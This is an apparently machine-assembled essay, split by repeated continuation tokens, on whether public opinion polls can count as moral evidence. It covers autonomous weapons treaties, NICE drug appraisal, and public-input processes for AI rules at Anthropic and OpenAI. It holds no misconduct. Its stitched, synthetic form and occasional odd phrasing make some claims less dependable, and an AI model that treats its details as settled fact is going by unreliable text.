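Human Rights Watch argued in *Heed the Call* that autonomous weapons would violate both standards. Its argument from humanity, which does not involve opinion, is that machines lack compassion and judgment and cannot understand the value of the lives they take.

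To assess the public conscience, Human Rights Watch looked at the opinions of the public and governments. It counted polls as evidence of public opinion, along with statements by Nobel laureates, religious leaders, AI researchers and technology companies. It cautioned that polls "by themselves, are not sufficient measures of the public conscience", partly because the wording of a question can influence the answers and partly because people may answer without thinking morally. It gave more weight to experts who had studied the issue at length.

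This is use as moral evidence. Without the polls, the report would still have its experts, its governments and the whole argument from humanity.

Human Rights Watch had a stake in how the polls were interpreted, since it had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban, and was coordinating it in 2018. It was open about this role, and Ipsos, the polling company, stated in its January 2019 release of the results that it had carried out the 2018 survey for Human Rights Watch and the campaign.

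### What the polls asked

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran the earliest of these polls. She described it in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The polling company YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on characteristics such as age, race, education and party. Fifty-five percent opposed the weapons, 26 percent favoured them and 18 percent were unsure. When asked a second question, 53 percent supported the new campaign for a ban.

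*Heed the Call* adds that 73 percent of active-duty troops in Carpenter's survey were opposed. The survey sampled 1,000 ordinary Americans, so it can have included very few troops, and the figure is weaker evidence than it would be from a survey of soldiers.

The other polls in the report had similar results. The Open Roboethics Initiative surveyed more than 1,000 people from 54 countries in 2015 and found 56 percent opposed. A 2018 Belgian poll found that 60 percent wanted their country to support an international ban and 23 percent did not. Ipsos then repeated its survey twice for the campaign (Human Rights Watch, 2019; Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong*, 2021).

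| Ipsos survey | Countries | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 or 25 (Human Rights Watch gives both numbers) | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| December 2020 | 28 | 62% | 21% | 17% |

In 2018, Ipsos began its question by mentioning a UN review of autonomous weapons, which covered moral issues as well as legal and strategic ones. Ipsos explained that these weapons, unlike current drones, would choose and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how people felt about their use in war. The description is fairly plain, though mentioning a moral review may prompt moral doubts.

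Ipsos asked about the use of the weapons, but Human Rights Watch wrote in its 2019 announcement that respondents opposed their "development". Ipsos did not ask about a treaty either. Someone could dislike the weapons and still want her country to develop them in case an enemy did. Carpenter and the Belgian pollsters did ask about a ban or a campaign for one, and both found a majority in favour. The difference may therefore not matter much in practice, but their surveys are better evidence for what Human Rights Watch wanted to show.

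The samples were uneven too. Ipsos questioned 500 to 1,000 people in each country. In 2020, the sample represented the general population in only 18 of the 28 countries. In the other ten, respondents were wealthier and better connected to the internet than their compatriots.

Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons, which helps to separate moral objections from practical ones. In 2020, 66 percent of opponents said the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Opponents made up 62 percent of the sample, so about 41 percent of everyone surveyed, a large minority, gave this reason. The share with moral objections may be higher, since 53 percent of opponents worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, which can also be a moral objection.

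The country results are less stable than the totals. Between January 2017 and December 2018, opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and by 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Mary Wareham, who led the campaign, concluded that public sentiment was "hardening". But Ipsos had slightly revised the question between the two surveys, and 23 months is a short time for a country's moral views to change. The swings may have been real, which would mean that many people's views were still loosely held, or they may have come from the wording or the sample, which would make the surveys a poor guide to individual countries.

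### Horowitz's experiments

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that opposition depended on context. For a 2016 article, he asked one group of Americans a question similar to Carpenter's without giving them any background. Forty-eight percent were opposed, 38 percent in favour and 15 percent unsure. Other groups first read a scenario in which, for example, the weapons would protect American troops or would be more effective than the alternatives.

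Support for autonomous weapons rose when they seemed more necessary. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, therefore thought it "too early to argue" that public opposition means the weapons violate the public conscience provision. He took no position on a ban. He used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country, although his result when he gave no background information resembled Carpenter's.

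In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter accused Horowitz of loading the question by telling people about possible benefits of the weapons but never about robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. A survey on torture could raise support in the same way, by stating that torture would work and that a bomb was about to go off. In her view, Horowitz had measured when people will set their moral concerns aside for practical reasons, which is exactly when a conscience is supposed to restrain them.

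Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure public conscience. Carpenter had already found opposition, so Horowitz tested how far it would hold when people heard the case for the weapons. He expected negative scenarios to increase opposition. He also doubted that a question without context is neutral. Most people know little about the subject and may have no settled view, and a pacifist who rejects autonomous weapons may be objecting to weapons rather than to autonomy.

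His experiments are useful as a forecast, since they suggest that a government that wanted these weapons could win over some of the public by promising to save its soldiers' lives. They do not show that the opposition Carpenter measured was unreal, or that it would survive a fair debate. Researchers would have to present the likely benefits and harms together to find that out. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a later survey experiment, tested arguments from the other side, about accidents, responsibility and human dignity.

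### Can a poll show public conscience?

Carpenter's best point is that opinion differs from conscience. If conscience means a belief about right and wrong, a poll that records only "support" or "oppose" cannot measure it, because people may support a weapon because of cost or national advantage. Carpenter therefore asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. She concluded that public opinion might be divided but the public conscience "clearly favors caution".

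The method is sensible, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sorts the answers. Carpenter counted protecting troops as a practical or self-interested reason, but a mother who wants a robot to take her son's place in battle may see that as a matter of conscience. In an article for Good Authority, Carpenter noted that few supporters mentioned foreign civilians, which suggests a narrow moral outlook. But a narrow moral reason is still a moral reason, and if the researcher removes all such answers, opponents will dominate the remaining ones.

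The full argument from polls to a ban needs several steps:

1. Most people who answer polls oppose autonomous weapons.
2. If most people who answer polls oppose a weapon, the public conscience condemns it.
3. States should ban any weapon that the public conscience condemns.
4. Therefore states should ban autonomous weapons.

The Martens Clause is relevant only to line 3, and does not fully establish it. The clause protects people when there is no treaty, but does not tell states to write one. To justify a new treaty, Human Rights Watch argues that a specific one would remove doubts about what the law already requires. It also quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2018 observation that concerns about humanity and public conscience had led states to negotiate weapons treaties before.

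Human Rights Watch adds the views of experts and governments to the polls, so it does not defend line 2 in this form. It takes the idea of consulting several sources from the jurist Theodor Meron, who thought a range of opinions would help guard against the immoral views that both governments and peoples can hold. This is prudent, but it also means that no majority can settle the matter alone, and that somebody must use a standard other than popularity to judge which views are immoral.

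*Heed the Call* reports in a footnote that 60 percent of Indian respondents in the 2017 Ipsos survey favoured using the weapons. If polls are evidence of conscience, this result is evidence that the conscience of a very large country permits their use. Human Rights Watch could reply that the clause refers to the conscience of humanity as a whole, or that the Indian respondents had not thought the issue through. Both replies are reasonable, but the second would apply equally to respondents in countries where most people were opposed.

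Using public conscience as evidence while trying to change it is also somewhat circular. Human Rights Watch recommended that governments speak out against the weapons "in order further to develop the existing public conscience". Campaigners are entitled to persuade people, and most moral progress has required persuasion. But Horowitz's point that political leaders shape opinion then applies to both sides, and a later poll will partly measure which side campaigned better.

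The precedent that Human Rights Watch relies on most, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, did not need polls. States adopted the ban before any army had used the weapons widely. Red Cross experts, UN agencies and governments had called them inhumane or "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity", and the Red Cross had run a campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. *Heed the Call* mentions no opinion survey in its account of the ban. Diplomats apparently judged the public conscience by what governments and institutions were willing to say publicly.

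Unlike such statements, a poll can reveal when most people disagree with officials and experts who claim to speak for humanity. The polls on autonomous weapons make it hard to say that only activists object, but they fall well short of showing that humanity has reached a shared judgment.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose preamble contains the Martens Clause. A group of government experts repeated the clause almost word for word in its draft of possible rules, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. The draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit, and required human judgement and control over the rest. It did not mention polls or explain how to identify the public conscience.

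The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the meeting's automatic transcript.

On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed to further talks aimed at developing rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest.

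Public opinion has not influenced those governments much. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, 59 percent of Russians and 52 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, compared with only 41 percent of Israelis. All three governments took the same side in Geneva.

Supporters of a treaty made little use of polls in the final months. In a statement to the experts, Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty (2026) argued for human control, predictable weapons and accountability. The Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), argued mainly from the duty to protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Neither cited a survey or mentioned the public conscience. Both were commenting on the wording of a draft, where a poll would have been out of place, so they had not necessarily abandoned the earlier argument, but their detailed proposals do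 not depend on it.

### Robots in care work

The European Commission's 2012 Eurobarometer survey, *Public attitudes towards robots*, covered 26,751 people in the 27 countries then in the European Union. Seventy percent had a positive view of robots. But when asked in which areas robots should be banned, 60 percent chose the care of children, elderly people and disabled people. Education came next, with 34 percent.

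The question invited people to name something to ban, which probably raised the numbers. It also covered very different robots in care work, such as a device that lifts a patient out of bed and a talking robot that replaces her visitors. Many people would presumably object only to the second.

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. Parliament did not include the survey with the 60 percent figure among the sources listed at the head of the resolution, and it did not ask for a ban. It argued that human contact is a fundamental part of care and that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care. It also accepted that robots could take over some routine tasks and help care workers.

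Parliament shares the public's worry, and some members may well have known about the survey. But Parliament gives its own reason in the resolution, and its recommendation is milder than the one most respondents chose. Parliament does not use the survey to classify here, or misuse it.

### Treatments at the end of life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. In 2009 it normally approved treatments costing up to £20,000 or £30,000 per QALY.

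That January, after a dispute over expensive cancer drugs, NICE told its committees that they could give extra weight to some treatments for dying patients. Normally, the patients had to have less than 24 months to live and the treatment had to extend their lives by at least three months. The group of patients also had to be small. In practice, the limit rose to about £50,000 per QALY.

Suppose a cancer drug costs £22,000 more than existing care and gives a patient an extra half a QALY. That is £44,000 per QALY, which is above the usual limit. If the committee multiplies the benefit by 1.7, the gain becomes 0.85, the cost falls to about £26,000 per weighted QALY, and the committee can approve the drug. Paying for it uses money that would have funded other patients' treatment, and that treatment would have produced more health.

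NICE therefore needed a reason to value a dying patient's months more than other people's. Its chairman, Michael Rawlins, and two colleagues wrote in 2010 that the public generally places special value on prolonging life when it is near its end. They were treating public preferences as moral evidence, but hardly anyone had measured those preferences, as critics had already objected when NICE consulted on the rule.

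Later surveys gave the claim little support. *Societal views on NICE, cancer drugs fund and value-based pricing criteria for prioritising medicines* (Linley and Hughes, 2013) reports a survey in which 4,118 British adults were asked to divide a fixed budget between different kinds of patient. Respondents favoured treatments for severe diseases and unmet needs, but did not support a premium for end-of-life treatments. *Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2018) reviews the wider research and reports mixed results.

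In 2022 NICE replaced its end-of-life rule with extra weight for severe illness. It now multiplies a treatment's benefits by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients stand to lose enough health compared with other people of the same age. A patient with a disabling disease can qualify even if she has decades to live. NICE had concluded that there was better evidence of public support for giving extra weight to severity than to closeness to death.

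### Where the bridging premise comes from

NICE's premise was that a public health service should reflect what the public values when it divides a limited budget. No treaty or statute required NICE to treat dying patients differently because of public values, so it had to defend the premise as policy. The premise is plausible, since the public both pays for the service and uses it. But the factual claim about what the public wanted did not hold up, and because NICE had tied its rule to that claim, new surveys could count against the rule.

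The European Parliament needed no bridging premise for care robots, because it did not argue from the survey.

Human Rights Watch has one advantage over NICE. Governments put the words "public conscience" into treaties, which gives campaigners a legal basis for arguing that the public's moral beliefs matter, at least for anyone who rejects the narrow reading. But the treaties do not equate conscience with majority opinion, or establish that an online panel of 500 people can represent a country. NICE's claim about public preferences was specific enough for a survey of 4,118 people to count against it, whereas nobody has said what poll result would show that the public conscience accepts autonomous weapons.

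## Do AI companies turn public opinion into rules for their models?

AI companies have turned public opinion into rules only on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to revise part of its written rules for ChatGPT after surveying a similar number of people in 19 countries. Neither company gave the public the final say over the models it sells. No treaty or statute required them to consult anyone, since a company writes the principles for its own models and can change them when it likes.

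### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a method called Constitutional AI, which relies on a written list of principles known as the constitution. The model writes pairs of answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Further training then steers it towards the kind of answer it picked, so changing the constitution changes what the model learns. When the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that studies public participation in technology, announced its partnership with Anthropic, it explained that it saw this as a way to give the public direct influence over a model.

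Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned votes into training:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. Screening questions removed people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone.
2. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They voted on at least 30 statements before adding their own, and contributed 1,127 in all.
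3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.
4. They ranked these by how widely participants agreed, and took statements from the top until they had 95 different ideas.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the request to participants as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" This asks people what a chatbot ought to do, not what they would buy or put up with, so the answers were at least the right kind of opinion for writing principles.

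To rank the statements in step 4, the researchers first used an algorithm to sort participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. They called the result group-aware consensus, and the lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723.

Suppose 86 percent of each group agree with a statement. Its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74, and it is included. Now suppose 98 percent of the larger group but only 60 percent of the smaller group agree with another statement. The larger group had nearly twice as many members, so about 85 percent of all participants agree, almost the same as for the first statement. But the score is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 0.59, so the second statement is excluded.

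*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of methods for giving AI systems values, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is fair in that popular principles won, but a statement needed more than a majority to qualify, since at least 72.3 percent of each group had to agree with it. The rule still protects a minority only if enough of its members vote alike for the algorithm to make them a group. If one person in twenty strongly objects to a principle, and the objectors are spread across both groups, their objection hardly affects the score.

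The researchers also made choices that affected the outcome. They settled on 95 ideas to match Anthropic's existing constitution, because they wanted to compare the two constitutions and feared that a list of a very different length might disrupt the training. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's principles, though Huang and colleagues think these made little difference among 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it was also an opinion about what an AI should do, and participants did not vote on it.

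### What the votes changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, showing all sides of a question, and accessibility for people with disabilities. They also described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The table gives the main scores. The last two rows are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The researchers calculated them from people's choices between the models' answers.

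| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 22 |

The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, and the difference in harmlessness barely was. A lead of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 percent of the time. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and religion. So the public's principles did not produce a worse chatbot, which was a worry at the time, and may have produced a slightly fairer one.

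The researchers also compared both models' answers to political questions with those that Americans give in surveys. Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles resembled the public less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer political questions the way a voter does. People's own beliefs differ from their views on how a machine should behave, so a company that trained its model to copy those beliefs would have ignored what these participants asked for.

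None of these tests measured how well the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues found some encouraging examples. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But they chose prompts they expected to bring out differences, and they had no general measure of how well the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions for AI models, noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle. Much of the moral difficulty lies in conflicts between principles, and the public constitution didn't specify how the model should resolve them.

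Within the experiment, the votes served as a mandate. Enough agreement was sufficient reason to include a principle that had passed moderation, and without the votes there would have been no public constitution. Huang and colleagues defended this by citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks that AI developers should look for principles people widely accept as fair rather than for the true moral theory. They argued that their process was a step towards this because every participant could speak and vote on equal terms. Their bridging premise was therefore that the procedure was fair, not that the public is usually right. It applies more easily to the 1,002 people who took part than to the Americans who didn't, and the researchers cautioned that the results might not reflect any other public.

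### What Anthropic kept

Very little of the public constitution reached Anthropic's commercial models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported in the model card that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for the rights of disabled people. Anthropic chose that principle itself, whereas in the experiment broad public agreement had been enough to put a principle into the constitution.

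Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces it as "a detailed description of Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior", which attributes the vision to the company, not the public. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments while drafting it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. Neither group is a sample of the public, so there is no survey to classify.

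Anthropic has since continued its consultations, holding talks with clergy, ethicists and other thinkers from over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It described these talks in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* in May 2026 and promised to hear from a wider range of people later. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude, Forgetting Us* reports that some participants received bound copies of the constitution, which several thought looked like scripture. A company can learn a great deal from such talks that it would not learn from a poll, but Anthropic chose whom to invite, and religious leaders may not think like other members of their traditions.

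Anthropic has also run a far larger survey. In March 2026 it published the answers of nearly 81,000 Claude users about how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared. *Societal Impacts*, the web page of the Anthropic team that does such research, says the team uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, so these answers could in principle affect the model. The respondents were volunteers, as visitors to the Moral Machine were, and most of the questions concerned their own lives. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, mentions that many users wanted more time for life outside work. She uses this as context for a passage on the benefits of AI and does not derive a rule from it.

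### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported that pilot studies asking people about the document had influenced some changes, but that the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

The larger exercise, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), followed that August. It surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. All had to be able to read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their choices, and rated or wrote criteria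 for a good answer.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's summary of the result, "We found they largely agree with the Spec," is too strong, because the participants agreed with one model's reading of a document they had not seen. OpenAI admits that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the text. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had already learned what people like. OpenAI could have separated the effect of this training from that of the Spec by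 having the same model rank the answers without the Spec and measuring how far agreement fell. However, OpenAI had chosen prompts on which people were likely to disagree, so agreement on ordinary requests might well be higher than 80 percent.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new wording for the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but the automated method can handle many more participants. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals from both methods internally and could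 reject them.

### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, reproduces the wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. A reader could take "general" to exclude a speech supporting a particular candidate. The new rule keeps the ban on manipulation but allows political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician or party. OpenAI classed such changes as clarifications, meaning that participants wanted something the Spec arguably already allowed.

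OpenAI turned down two other proposals, at least for the time being:

- **Political content tailored to particular people or groups.** Many participants wanted more of it. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals.
- **Erotica for consenting adults.** A large share of participants supported this, and OpenAI had already said that it intended to allow it. It postponed the change because it needed more research and product work to make it safe.

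OpenAI agreed with the public on erotica and disputed only the timing, but it overruled the public on political targeting and gave a good reason. A participant who sees one request for a letter to undecided voters in her town may think it harmless, and she may be right about that letter. But she wasn't asked what would happen if a campaign sent a million different letters, each written to suit its recipient. OpenAI listed this as a limitation of the study, since people had judged each case in isolation without weighing one principle against another.

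OpenAI used the survey as moral evidence. It gave the participants' preferences some weight, named opposing considerations, and sometimes decided against the participants. Without the survey, the clarification about political content would lose one of its reasons, but OpenAI could still defend it as clearer drafting. To justify using the survey this way, OpenAI therefore needs to show only that the views of the people who use its models count for something.

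### The survey's second life

In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria that participants had written and rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes a full version with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt.

The shorter version is tidier but leaves out disagreement. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage to several wives, in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full version, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary; under another, it should explain the Islamic context. The shorter version omits both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

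Even four popular criteria may conflict. Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Participants' merged criteria required the model both to stay neutral, without expressing personal opinions, and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would endorse each criterion separately, but the second is a moral opinion, and a parent whose religion rejects it would not think the answer neutral. The ratings don't show which criterion should take priority, so whoever turns the two into a rule has to decide.

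Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria by scoring new answers against them and asking 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank those answers. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better than they predicted individual preferences, putting about 75 percent of pairs in the right order.

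In the release, Hitzig and colleagues write that the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's, that a higher score is not always better, and that a score does not endorse the preferences behind it. They also warn that training models to maximize the scores could reward answers that meet the criteria only superficially and could amplify harmful criteria. By contrast, research systems that compute moral decisions from people's votes do treat such preferences as a target.

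OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes, and that the company is investing in methods such as collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. According to the same article, any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Surveying 1,000 people may well improve the rules, but it doesn't give humanity control of them, because OpenAI's staff can still rewrite them without the public's agreement.

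### Meta's community forums

OpenAI's participants ranked answers without hearing what anyone else thought. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a community forum on generative AI for about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. These participants, by contrast, discussed the issues in small online groups, read briefing material and put questions to experts, and they answered the same questionnaire before and after. Another forum in 2024 dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

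An ordinary poll records what people think now, while a forum of this kind tries to find out what they would think if they knew more and had heard some objections. In the 2023 forum, majorities were willing to let chatbots seem human and draw on past conversations, as long as users knew about it. A condition like this is more useful to someone drafting a rule than a yes or no, because it shows what people are worried about.

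Deliberation has drawbacks too. The organisers choose the briefing material and the experts, which gives them another way to influence the answers. And once participants have spent hours on a subject, they no longer resemble the public they came from. Their answers are better moral evidence than a quick poll, but they are a worse forecast of how users who have never discussed the matter will react. The forum's results also describe opinions rather than decisions, so unless Meta links a particular rule to a particular result, a reader can conclude at most that Meta had the results as context.

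### The questions and the veto

Critics object that the companies choose the questions and keep a veto, then claim public support. The companies do choose the questions and keep a veto. OpenAI selected the prompts and used its own models to write the possible answers, and Anthropic's researchers and their partners decided which statements were irrelevant. These choices limit what the public can weigh in on. OpenAI asked how a chatbot should respond to requests about politics, sex and conspiracy theories, but it could also have asked whether the chatbot should carry advertising.

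The criticism that AI companies claim too much does not apply to Anthropic's 2026 constitution, because Anthropic presents it as its own vision. It does apply to OpenAI's statement that people largely agree with the Spec, and even more to the suggestion that such surveys help to keep humanity in control.

OpenAI's veto is easier to defend. If OpenAI had promised to adopt whatever participants preferred, it would now help political campaigns write a different message for each voter. A veto lets a company treat a survey as evidence rather than a mandate, and official bodies that have used public opinion responsibly have kept one. British ministers, for instance, declined to set a stricter safety standard for self-driving cars, even though a survey suggested that a stricter one would increase public support.

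But those ministers answer to Parliament and can be removed by voters, whereas OpenAI's reviewers answer to the company. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. That is a normal goal for a business, but it means that a reviewer may reject a popular proposal because it is dangerous or because it would embarrass the company, and an outsider can't easily tell which. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, finds real philosophical engagement in Anthropic's constitution but argues that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. Principles the public has voted for have the same weakness, since a company that can veto a proposal can also drop one it has already adopted.

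OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults such as tone, which users can often change themselves, and the least over fixed limits, which they can't change. This is reasonable because many fixed limits protect people outside the conversation, whose safety should not depend on a majority vote of users. But it also leaves the company to make the decisions that affect the most people.

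Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code they used to build the constitution, and OpenAI published its participants' answers. Other researchers can use these to test whether a different selection rule would have produced different principles, but they cannot repeat OpenAI's internal review. OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals, so it does not know whether they would recognise the new wording as what they had asked for. It could find out fairly easily, since 685 of them came back for the follow-up study of their criteria.

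## What happens when average moral opinion becomes a machine's target?

At OpenAI, a person could read a popular proposal and reject it. Engineers can also skip that review by feeding survey answers into a program that picks whatever people prefer on average. The machine then follows the average, but since this involves no drafted rule, nobody has to supply the bridging premise that the average preference should be followed. Researchers built such a system from the Moral Machine answers before the study appeared in *Nature*.

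### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, describe the system. Three of them had also worked on the Moral Machine, and the team realised that its data could help "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". The method has four steps:

1. Collect people's choices between two outcomes. The team had 18 million choices from 1.3 million visitors.
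2. Estimate how much weight each visitor gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of characters, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are athletes, doctors or dogs.
3. Average everyone's weights into a single list.
4. In a new dilemma, add up the weights for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose one visitor's choices suggest weights of 3 for sparing a child, 2 for an adult and 0.5 for a dog, while another's suggest 1, 2 and 0.5. A car must hit either an adult or both a child and a dog. The first visitor would save the child and the dog, by 3.5 to 2. The second would save the adult, by 2 to 1.5. Their average weights are 2, 2 and 0.5, so a car that uses the averages saves the child and the dog, by 2.5 to 2. The child and the adult count equally in the averages, so the dog's weight determines who is saved.

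Averaging is practical because a car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models. In 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, the averaged list picked the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time. That figure measures how closely averaging reproduces the simulated vote. It does not show that the choices were right or how well the models represent the visitors, since nobody knew how the visitors would have voted on those dilemmas.

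Noothigattu and colleagues followed the average because ethicists have not agreed on the true principles of ethics, so the team proposed using an approximation drawn from society's opinions. They also cite an earlier suggestion that individual moral mistakes may be "washed out in the aggregate". But averaging cancels out only mistakes that point in different directions, and it preserves a bias that most visitors share. For example, the system learns only from visitors' answers to the dilemmas, so it picks up their bias towards high-status characters but not their later requests for equal treatment.

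Average opinion is binding within the program, because no other consideration can override the highest score. But Noothigattu and colleagues meant it as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what to do. In Germany, the averaged weights would therefore decide little, because the law already bars driverless vehicles from weighing personal characteristics.

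The team also acknowledged that visitors may be badly informed or hasty, and that about 14 choices per person may be too few to learn from. In their simulations, even 30 choices per voter led to the right winner only 84.3 percent of the time. They asked whether a car should "really take into account things like gender and profession", and noted that the data leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They blamed at least some of these problems on their first version rather than on the approach.

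Some of the same researchers applied the method at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen volunteers, employees, and representatives of donors and recipients, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs of options. The bridging premise is much easier to accept here, because people who run a charity or depend on it have a good claim to decide how it shares out food, while visitors to a website have no comparable claim to decide which stranger a car should hit.

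### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 60 of 100 voters always want the car to protect its passenger, and the other 40 always want it to protect the pedestrian. If the car follows the majority each time, the 40 will not have decided a single case after 1,000 crashes, although they make up two-fifths of the voters.

If 60 out of 100 people vote to save a car's passenger and 40 vote to save a pedestrian, averaging their votes doesn't produce a compromise. When a vote for the passenger counts as +1 and a vote for the pedestrian as −1, the average is (60 − 40) ÷ 100 = +0.2. The car can only go one way, and any positive average sends it into the pedestrian, even one that is much closer to zero than to +1.

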